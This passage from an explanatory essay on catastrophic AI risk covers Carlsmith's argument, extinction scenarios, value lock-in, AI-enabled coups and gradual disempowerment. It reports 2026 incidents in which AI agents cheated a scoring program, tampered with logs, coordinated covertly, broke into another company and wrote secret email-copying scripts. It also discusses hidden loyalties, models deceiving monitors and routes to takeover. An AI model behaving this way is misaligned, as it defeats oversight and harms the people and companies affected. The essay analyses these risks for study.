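Multiplying a long list of probabilities can also make almost anything look unlikely. People are reluctant to give any single premise 99%, so each additional premise tends to lower the total. They may also fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier premises had come true. As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

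The total also leaves out some routes to the same outcome. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### Objections and replies

Predictions about technology decades ahead have a poor record, which is a reason to doubt the capability premise. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt, but thinks a probability below about 10% for it would be strangely confident. The premise looks stronger now than it did in 2021, when he could not tell whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, did anything like planning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models are becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents also planned and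 carried out a break-in at another company.

Even if people can build such systems, they may not need them. Translating a document or classifying a protein requires no strategy, and an economy could perhaps run on many specialized tools. Carlsmith replies that planning is useful for much of the work people want to automate, and that it may emerge anyway as systems become more sophisticated. People can create an incentive to build dangerous systems without wanting the danger. If the cheapest tables to make are flammable, people who want tables create an incentive to make flammable ones. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, which is strong evidence of an incentive to automate at least one kind of complex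 work.

The alignment premise is harder to judge. A system doesn't need perfect aims to be safe, as long as it never seeks power in the situations it actually meets. Developers can train it heavily against any power-seeking they observe, limit what it can do, and test it before release. But they can't directly inspect a system's aims, and a system that recognized a test might behave well until its release. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a separate premise that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Companies might also release a system they had doubts about because they feared losing to a competitor.

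Recent experience gives the reply some support. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures that Paul Christiano gave in November. Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that developers who penalize a model for cheating sometimes teach it to cheat more cleverly. If so, training against observed misbehavior, the main remedy in the objection, can make misbehavior harder to detect.

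Carlsmith's harm premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. That is a tenth of the 10 trillion dollars that Bostrom and Cirkovic treat as a clear global catastrophe, so the premise could be true without a global catastrophe. Smaller failures would probably come first, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to respond. Carlsmith gives this considerable weight, but he doubts that everyone would respond well, since AI developers differ in how careful they are and countries have cooperated poorly on problems such as climate change.

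The gap between a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity is much larger. After a serious accident, governments could ban a whole class of systems. People have held back from technologies before, such as nuclear power after accidents and human cloning. Carlsmith agrees that such a response might be enough, but it could fail if AI improved too quickly for governments to keep up, or if safe systems cost so much more that careless developers outcompeted careful ones. Misaligned systems already in use might behave well for years, until an attempt to take power was likely enough to succeed. Copies of the same system could also coordinate better than human conspirators, and they could pay, persuade or blackmail people to do physical work for them.

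### Extinction, collapse and survival without control

Carlsmith's disempowerment premise leaves open whether anyone dies. AI researchers often state their "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios notes that some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. Two people who both say 10% may therefore be predicting quite different things.

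Sienicki and Sienicki ask three separate questions: whether people survive, whether civilization keeps or can regain the capacity for a viable future, and whether people have any real influence over that future.

| Outcome | Do people survive? | Does civilization keep or regain its capacity? | Do people influence its future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No |
| Irreversible collapse | Possibly | No | Perhaps over what is left |
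| Permanent disempowerment | Possibly | Possibly, and it may even prosper | No |

An AI takeover could lead to any of these. Irreversible collapse may be the least likely to suit the AI, because the AI would depend on factories for chips and on power stations for electricity.

Extinction would be very hard to bring about. In 2025 a team at RAND published a study of how an AI might do it. They did not ask whether an AI would try, only whether it could succeed. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to prove this wrong. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*:

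- Firing all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Fallout has the limits described earlier, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to get to communities that had isolated themselves.
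- Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but much stronger greenhouse gases exist. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The Sociable, a technology news site, quotes the study's team as calling the mass production of these gases "a true extinction threat". The team added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

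Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions, and could keep operating without people to maintain it.

The need for a deliberate aim is the most doubtful of these. RAND argues that nobody could make enough of the gases by accident. That is convincing while people run the factories, but an AI that controlled the world's industry might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of something else. Christiano similarly thinks many people could die after a takeover because they could no longer keep their environment habitable.

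A commenter on Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* raised a further objection, arguing that killing a population is easy for whoever already controls it. An AI in control could order some people to kill others, as past regimes have done, and would not need to hurry. If this is right, the takeover is the difficult step, and the difficulty of killing everyone while people can still fight back is little evidence about whether an AI could gain control.

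This also affects which precautions help. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching for pandemics. These steps would make extinction less likely whether or not AI was the cause, but they would do much less to prevent a takeover that left people alive.

### Whether AI successors could make up for the loss

Carlsmith's last premise is that it would be an existential catastrophe if an AI took over and humanity never regained control. The main objection is that the AI might go on to create something good.

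Greaves argues that human extinction would be very bad, from an impartial point of view, because humans combine high intelligence with a high capacity for well-being. If an AI with both qualities replaced us, the future might be as valuable as it would have been with humans. Even an AI with no feelings could kill everyone without causing an existential catastrophe, provided it then created enormous numbers of other beings with good lives. The killing would still be a global catastrophe and an atrocity.

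Carlsmith doubts the view, held by some people, that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is right and act on it. An AI built to lose at chess would get better at losing if it were made more intelligent, but it would not start trying to win or to reduce poverty. He also notes that intelligent people have committed many atrocities. Other reasons for optimism are harder to assess, such as the chance that the AI systems would be conscious and happy, or would share some human values. Carlsmith still puts the probability of catastrophe at 95%, though he says he hasn't thought about this premise very much.

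Christiano argues that an AI takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died, which is a reason to reject it whatever the AI does with its power. Carlsmith takes a more moderate position. He accepts that people may eventually have good reasons to share power with AI systems, and that some of these systems may have moral claims of their own. But he thinks people should make that choice deliberately and with understanding, rather than have it forced on them by systems they no longer control.

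Someone with a special concern for humanity may also reject Greaves's point, because they think no number of happy machines could replace humanity. And on some "person-affecting" theories of ethics, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, good lives for future beings would not compensate the people the AI had killed.

This disagreement affects the estimated chance of an existential catastrophe but not of a takeover. A reader who thought AI successors had an even chance of creating a good future would lower the probability of the last premise from 95% to 50%. Carlsmith's estimate of existential catastrophe would then fall from 5.1% to 2.7%, but the probability that humanity loses power would stay at 5.4%.

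### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Three researchers from other organizations spent a total of six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their investigation.

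In his summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI had put the agents in separate, isolated environments, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the scoring worked.

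Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* dates the break-in to July 11–13 and says OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the break-in ended. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said at the newspaper's conference that the agents had also taken control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

The incident is fairly strong evidence for the capability premise. The agents planned over several days, divided up work and reasoned about the systems judging them. Their understanding of power seems to have been narrow, though, since they used it to influence a test score. To do so, they gained access to other people's computers, which is power-seeking on a small scale.

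OpenAI said it had not intended the agents' actions, so they count as misaligned. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in a forum discussion of the report. Training had apparently produced some resistance to wrongdoing, but not reliably enough to stop hundreds of other agents from taking part. The incident also happened during a test, whereas Carlsmith's harm premise is about deployed systems. An AI can evidently do damage outside the laboratory before it is released, and his total may leave out this route too.

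In September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment and revealed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). On November 18 it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behavior came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If so, a safety measure caused misalignment, which supports the premise that alignment is hard.

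Business Standard also describes an Axios report in which anonymous sources claim that some unreleased models conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. Outsiders can't check these claims. If true, they weaken the argument that testing will reveal dangerous systems before release.

A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Hugging Face incident arguably met this definition for several days, but it was far from catastrophic. Nobody died, no published account suggests damage approaching a trillion dollars, and OpenAI contained the agents after discovering what they had done. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't establish the others. The incident shows that a failure can start, spread between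 agents and go unnoticed for days, but it gives no evidence that people would be unable to recover.

Christiano sees a closer resemblance to an attempted takeover. He thinks the agents followed almost the same course, but didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Nobody knows how large a change in training or circumstances would produce the two missing traits. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot and said it might be the last. Carlsmith's more hopeful scenarios depend on people learning from such warnings, so the response of governments and companies matters as much as the incident itself.

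Christiano believes there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and he hopes that more careful development will make it much lower. He acknowledges that these estimates are not based on a quantitative model or on similar past events. They are one expert's judgment, and other experts disagree.

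The figures in Carlsmith's table can be used to estimate how much the new evidence could matter. Treating the capability and incentives premises as certain, while keeping his other figures, raises the total from 5.1% to 9.9%. Also raising the alignment premise from 40% to 60% brings it to 14.8%. But the incidents provide the least evidence about the disempowerment premise, and halving that figure to 20% would then lower the total to 7.4%.

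## Lock-in and entrenched power

People could also lose control of the future to other people. If a small group took over the world and nobody could ever remove it, everyone else might be as powerless as after an AI takeover. This kind of entrenched power is a form of lock-in.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in by how predictable the future becomes. Before a lock-in, nobody could say with much confidence how some important feature of the world will turn out in the long run, but afterwards a very well-informed observer could rule out most possibilities. For example, three ideologies might each have about a one-in-three chance of dominating the next million years. If one of them wins a world war and its chance rises to 98%, the war has locked in that ideology, even if nobody alive realizes it.

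Ord's *The Precipice* describes lock-in as key features of a civilization becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this wording because how hard a feature is to change depends on who is trying to change it. An all-powerful dictator could free everyone tomorrow, but it may be certain that he never will.

### What can be locked in

A lock-in of rulers, of values or of institutions leaves different things open.

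| What is locked in | What can still change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers | Their aims and laws | An undying dictator who converts to a new religion |
| Values | The people in charge | A priesthood that replaces its leaders but never its creed |
| Institutions | Leaders and policies | A constitution that guarantees elections, whoever wins them |

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that whether values persist matters much more than whether a particular person or regime survives. For example, a dictator's death does his subjects little good if his successor shares all his beliefs.

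Lock-ins also vary in how firm they are and how long they last. A constitution with a 99% chance of lasting a century would be very secure by historical standards, but Finnveden and colleagues reserve the term "global value lock-in" for values that last at least millions of years. A lock-in can withstand some pressures but not others. A constitution might survive any coup or invasion but be changed by a popular vote.

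The definition covers good lock-in as well as bad. People might want to lock in basic human rights, or a ban on weapons that could destroy civilization. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson quotes MacAskill on "the lock-in paradox", the idea that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to do this might cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

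Power can also be concentrated without being locked in. Stalin controlled the Soviet Union almost completely, but his successors began to undo his policies within a few years of his death. Even a dictator who ruled the whole world might later give up power. But MacAskill thinks such a dictatorship would affect the very long run, because most dictators would want to entrench themselves and none would have to listen to opposing arguments. Conversely, if several countries could each defend their territory forever, the division of power between them would be locked in even though nobody ruled the world.

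### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

Hitler's promised thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years. In a chapter of the volume that Bostrom and Cirkovic edited, Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes like Hitler's were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. Totalitarian governments try to control almost every part of life to change how people think and behave. Ordinary authoritarian governments, which mostly want obedience, have been quite durable.

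Nazi Germany fell because other countries conquered it. In Caplan's view, Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and would have stayed in power for life if he had pursued a less aggressive foreign policy, as his generals wanted. This leaves out the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, but by then Germany was losing the war.

Stalin and Mao were less expansionist, and both ruled until they died. Their systems changed because their successors did not share their commitment. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and denounced his crimes, which demoralized loyal communists everywhere. Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985 and began moderate reforms, but he lost control of them, and they ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle after Mao's death in 1976 and gradually moved the country towards a market economy.

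Caplan points out that the Soviet and Maoist systems were most secure when they worked worst, so their failures alone don't explain why they ended. Stalin and Mao held power firmly while millions of their subjects starved, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. The new leaders could have kept the systems going but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to do so.

Caplan thinks the main reason for this loss of belief was that people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier, and senior party members were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime could shut out foreign influence, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then fall behind in technology and wealth until its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk. So a totalitarian government has to choose between exposing its future leaders to demoralizing comparisons with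 freer countries and becoming dangerously weak.

The leaders of a totalitarian world government would see no better way of life elsewhere, and they could let science and the economy stagnate without fear of falling behind. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as stable, though each state would have to keep up with the others. One of them might also break apart, and if a piece of it liberalized, the remaining totalitarian states would look bad by comparison.

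New technology could help totalitarian regimes survive a change of leader. Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would make much difference, because the post-Stalin Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He sees a greater danger to such a regime in secret sceptics who rise through the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify them, and drugs might make them docile. Medicine that stopped ageing would largely remove the need for a successor. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had had access to it.

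His 5% estimate for a world totalitarian regime that arises within a thousand years and lasts at least another thousand depends heavily on how many countries there are. It also depends on who controls the technology:

| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| The number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents are free to choose how to use it | 3% |
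| No further information | 5% |
| Genetic screening becomes cheap, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures imply that Caplan put the chance of a single world government at 20% at most, since 25% of 20% is the full 5%. On the blog Econlib (2008), he added that a world totalitarian order is probably more likely than most people think.

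The historical evidence for this is thin. Caplan acknowledges that the Soviet bloc's communist governments fell in such quick succession that they count as roughly one case. He also gave little weight to AI. Bostrom had suggested to him that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the others, and Caplan replied that modern communications would stop it from keeping its monopoly long enough. His 5% estimate therefore hardly includes the route to world dictatorship that more recent writers fear most.

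### How AGI could keep a regime in place

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that anyone will build one. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and that the institution already dominates the world's economy and armed forces. They then have to show that the institution could preserve its goal, pursue it faithfully and prevent anyone or anything from disrupting it.

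| Step | What has undermined governments in the past | Example | What AGI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the goal | Ageing and death | Stalin's and Mao's successors changed course | AI systems don't age, and exact copies can replace any that fail |
| Carry it out faithfully | Rebellion by insiders | Soldiers join a coup or decline to stop it | Loyal AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials |
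| Carry it out faithfully | Technological and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | The institution tests its AI systems against new ideas, or halts change |
| Prevent disruption | Foreign intervention | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany | No rival power is left |
| Prevent disruption | Popular revolt | A crowd overwhelms the security forces | Loyal AI systems greatly outnumber the population |

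Preserving a goal is hard for people because words are ambiguous. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a moral problem that arose two thousand years later. But an institution with AGI could store a whole artificial mind that had spent years discussing the goal with the founders, and consult it whenever a new case came up. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

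The stored mind must not change as its hardware decays. Computers can prevent such changes by keeping several copies of all data and going by the majority. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies has a 0.03% chance, and the majority of nine has about a 1 in 80 million chance. This works only if the errors are independent. A meteorite could destroy all nine copies if they were in one data centre, so the institution would also have to spread its copies around the world and replace any it lost.

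Faithful execution is the least certain part of the argument. The founders would have to align an AI, that is, give it the aims they intend, and the AI would have to keep those aims as it learned about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution without competitors would find alignment easier than today's developers do, because it could settle for AI no more intelligent than people, spend decades testing it and ban any system that was faster but less reliable.

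An AI's aims could drift because learning changes it. In people, values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and factual beliefs, so new experience can alter them, and the same may be true of AI. The institution could respond in several ways:

- It could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly.
- For important decisions, it could start up many copies of the original mind, brief each of them differently and see whether they agreed.
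- Copies that had learned less could supervise the ones doing research, and approve or reject each new idea.
- If some argument kept changing the minds of its AI systems, the institution could prevent them from encountering it.

In the extreme case, the institution could stop all progress in philosophy and technology so that no new situation ever arose. Its values might be incoherent, but it would prevent anyone from finding out. Finnveden and colleagues note that repeatedly resetting and interrogating minds might itself be a moral catastrophe if those minds were conscious.

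An institution that kept its goal intact would still have to survive disasters and enemies. Its machines could run on nuclear power if an asteroid or a volcano darkened the sky, and diseases wouldn't affect them. Strikes by human opponents would have little effect, because the institution wouldn't need their labour. It would mainly have to prevent opponents from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space to found a rival civilization.

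It could, if necessary, assign an AI to watch every person on Earth. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power at least comparable to a human brain's. At that price, constant surveillance of 8.3 billion people would cost about $730 trillion a year, roughly six times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After a hundredfold fall, the cost would be about $7 trillion a year, or 6% of today's output, and AGI might make the economy far larger. Most people would probably not need constant surveillance, which would reduce the cost further.

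Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid but are less sure about faithful execution, since they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could safely stagnate completely. Leaving aside aliens, they think a society could more likely than not remain stable for a trillion years.

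### More ways to make values last

In much of his essay for Forethought, MacAskill accepts this argument and looks for other routes to the same result, several of which don't require a world government.

Rulers could entrench their power by designing the preferences of the population. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences, and parents may be able to choose some of their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects were designed to love him wouldn't need secret police to stay in power. In a democracy, moral progress might stop by accident if each generation gave its children slightly stronger versions of the moral views it already held.

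People might also change themselves. A religious zealot could remove his own capacity for doubt, and communities might pressure their members to show loyalty by doing the same. This would matter most if the zealot lived indefinitely and kept his power.

Two countries that didn't trust each other could rely on AI systems built to enforce a treaty between them. Each would need a way to inspect the other's systems, which nobody can yet do reliably. If the arrangement worked, the treaty could outlast both governments.

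Competition between countries might also end if defence became much easier than attack. New weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches, but there might one day be no important weapons left to invent. MacAskill thinks the vast distances between stars might make settled star systems almost impossible to conquer. Whoever claimed them first could then keep them indefinitely, and a race or an auction might decide the initial division.

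A regime doesn't need any of these technologies at the start. Suppose a world government is very likely to hold power for 10 years. It uses that time to secure the next 20, then those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls the point at which a regime can keep extending its life like this "lock-in escape velocity".

How well this works depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls from one stage to the next. If the government had a 90% chance of surviving each stage, its chance of completing the 17 stages needed to pass a million years would be only 17%. If the risk of failure instead started at 10% and halved with each stage, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. A usurper therefore doesn't need permanent power at the start, as long as he makes each stage sufficiently safer than the last.

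MacAskill thinks attempts at lock-in are likely because rulers have often tried to suppress rival values. In the 13th century, for example, the Catholic Church's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, roughly how widely possible futures differ in value, will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgment and assumes that AGI is likely to arrive soon and speed up technological progress enormously.

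### Whether values would drift and rivals would persist

Hanson thinks MacAskill concluded too quickly in his 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, that immortality would make values permanent. Cities, companies and nations can last far longer than any person, but their values often change a great deal. Computer programs can last indefinitely, but programmers keep rewriting them, and old programs stop working as everything around them changes. Hanson also doubts that an AI would keep its values neatly separate from everything else it knew.

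The safeguards described in *AGI and Lock-in*, published a year later, partly answer this. Cities and companies change partly because new people join them, and they have had no way to restore their founders from a backup. But a backup is useful only if the original was aligned correctly, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is discouraging on that point. A dictator who relied on similar systems would have good reason to fear for his own safety. If alignment remains unsolved as AI becomes more capable, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, rather than politics continuing as before.

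Even a perfectly stable set of values would not be locked in worldwide if its holders had strong rivals. Hanson can easily imagine a decentralized world of immortals who keep competing. He thinks one power could take over everything only if a single AI quickly became more capable than the rest of humanity combined, which he considers unlikely.

MacAskill argues in a 2025 essay that even a small lead in AI could become decisive. If AI helped to build better AI, progress could keep accelerating, and the leading country or coalition might soon dominate everyone else. Caplan's objection still applies, since rivals could steal or copy the technology before the leader had used it. Who is right depends on how fast AI improves and how well its owners can protect it, both of which could change from year to year. MacAskill's point about defence also limits how well rivalry can prevent lock-in, because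 powers that can't conquer each other may each lock in their own values at home.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether longer lives would make rulers more secure. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if ageing were eliminated, apparently because most would soon lose power for some other reason. This doesn't contradict Caplan, whose argument concerns a few unusually secure regimes whose leaders died in office. But it suggests that immortality would do little for a ruler who was still vulnerable to coups.

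In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to reduce global risks, judges that a lasting totalitarian regime is not particularly likely. Such a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems, as well as resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world.

### Small risks over long periods

A regime that overcame all these obstacles would still face some risk of collapse each year. If the risk is constant at k, the chance of lasting n years is

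(1 − k)ⁿ

If the risk of ending is 1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. Solving the same formula for an even chance of lasting a million years gives a risk of about 0.69 divided by a million, or roughly 0.00007% a year.

| Chance of collapse each year | Average lifespan | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
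| 1% | 100 years | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | Almost zero |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | Almost zero |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 0.00007% | 1.4 million years | 99.9% | 50% |

No government has come close to the last two rows. Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. A regime that faced only those hazards, and was no better protected from them than humanity is today, would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. To do better, it would have to withstand natural hazards better than present-day civilization can, and also be almost perfectly safe from mistakes, rebellions and changes of mind.

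The formula may underestimate how long regimes last if they become safer with age. It can also mislead when the risk is unknown. Suppose a new regime has a 90% chance of facing a 1% yearly risk of ending, and a 10% chance of having found a way to reduce that risk to one in ten million. It then has about a 9% chance of lasting a million years, almost entirely because it might be the very stable kind. Using the average risk, about 0.9% a year, would put that chance near zero. The long record of fallen empires shows that most regimes face high risks, but it doesn't rule out an exception created by AGI.

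Even the most stable regime might eventually meet another civilization. Hanson expects Earth's descendants to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever" is not really at issue. That is true, but Earth should remain habitable for about the same length of time, so the lock-in would be permanent for people who never left the planet.

### How a small group could use AI to take power

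Nearly all of the argument so far depends on someone first gaining a dominant position. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how this might happen. Coups have always needed people to drive the tanks, run the ministries and keep the power stations working, and many have failed because soldiers or officials refused. If AI can do this work, a usurper may no longer need their consent. The report identifies three features of advanced AI that could make a coup easier.

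The most visible route to entrenched power is a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person. As governments and armies replace staff with AI, someone has to decide whose orders the systems will follow. A head of state could insist that military robots obey him personally, perhaps arguing that a clear chain of command is safer. These robots would carry out illegal orders that human soldiers, who swear an oath to a constitution, might refuse. He would not need secrecy, because power might pass to him through a series of procurement decisions that each looked reasonable.

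Hidden loyalties would be harder to notice. An AI system could appear to serve its users or the law while secretly working for someone else, such as the head of the company that built it, a few of its engineers or a foreign government that had tampered with its training. It might pass every test and act only when whoever it secretly served had a chance to seize power. AI already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and an AI that helped to build its successors could pass a hidden loyalty on to them. An army that bought systems from several suppliers might then find that they were all loyal to the same person.

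Exclusive access means that a few people can use much more powerful AI than anyone else. The leaders of an AI company might keep their best model for internal use and run millions of copies of it. The copies could plan a coup, find weaknesses in other countries' computer networks, design weapons or work out how to win over particular officials. Opponents might have weaker models or none. Even a temporary advantage could be enough, since a coup may take only days.

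Loyal AI workforces, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to AI models can reinforce each other. Company leaders with exclusive access to a model could use it to plant hidden loyalties in the systems they sell to the army, and a president with a loyal AI workforce could order the company to give him exclusive access. None of these factors guarantees success in seizing power. A usurper would still have to overcome armed forces he didn't control, and other countries might intervene.

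The incidents of 2026 are also relevant, although none was an attempted coup. One agent refused to join OpenAI's July break-in, so training can lead at least some AI systems to refuse, as some soldiers do. But hundreds of other agents took part, which suggests that such refusals are not yet a dependable protection. Another agent wrote scripts to secretly copy email. These resemble what an AI with a hidden loyalty might produce, although nobody is known to have planned them.

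A usurper who replaced his human helpers with AI would lose the people most likely to notice if the AI stopped obeying him. He could use one AI system to check another, but two systems from the same developer might share the same hidden loyalty or flaw. His coup might therefore succeed but leave the AI systems in control instead of him.

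## Gradual loss of human influence without a takeover

People could lose control of the future without any person or AI trying to take it from them. In gradual disempowerment, companies, officials and consumers hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, until people can no longer change the direction of their society. This risk doesn't clearly fit a classification that has one category for rogue AI and another for would-be dictators.

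### Why societies serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people's work and consent. This dependence gives governments and employers a reason to keep people healthy, skilled and willing to cooperate. It may matter even more than elections do, but it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

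In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of national output, and consumer spending about 70%. People earn money by working, and their spending largely determines what companies produce. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. If AI could do nearly all cognitive work, workers would have few other tasks to move to. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that let AI decide. The decline in human influence might begin before AI was capable of this work, since students would have little reason to spend years learning a profession they expected AI to take over soon.

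Culture has also depended on people, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI can write, recommend and repeat ideas without human followers. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. This did little harm, but it may be an early case of a cultural pattern that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

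People might grow richer while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss "relative disempowerment" if people live well but control a shrinking share of the economy, and "absolute disempowerment" if they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need was a major reason states became more responsive. A government that wanted productive workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

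Suppose AI takes over most work. Wages shrink, and the government collects most of its revenue from the profits of companies that run AI. If the share that comes from people's wages and spending falls from 80% to 20%, to use invented figures, a general strike that halves this part of its income would cost the government 10% of its revenue instead of 40%.

Some governments already live largely on income that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Political scientists call these rentier states, and oil exporters are the usual example. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. The precedent is imperfect, since Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, ministries and oil platforms, so neither it nor any other oil state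 shows what would happen if a government hardly needed its people.

Such a government would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Elections might continue, but officials would increasingly rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws, and voters might find the results too complicated to criticize.

People without jobs would also need an income. The obvious remedy is for the state to tax the AI companies and pay everyone. This would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They would therefore rely more on their influence over the state, just as that influence was declining.

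Protest would be one remaining check, but the automated forces that would make a coup easier could also put down protests, and AI surveillance might let the government stop protests before they began. The government may have bought these systems only to save money or keep up with a rival country.

Meanwhile, the companies that supplied most of the state's revenue could lobby for rules that favoured further automation and pay for media that made it popular. More automation would reduce wages again, and the state would need its citizens even less. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, because people would no longer have the money, labour and political leverage to undo it.

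Much of this argument depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people in almost every role, which Kulveit and colleagues consider a serious possibility but do not try to prove. The argument also explains the loss of influence better for most citizens than for the owners of the AI companies.

### Harms that accumulate and interact

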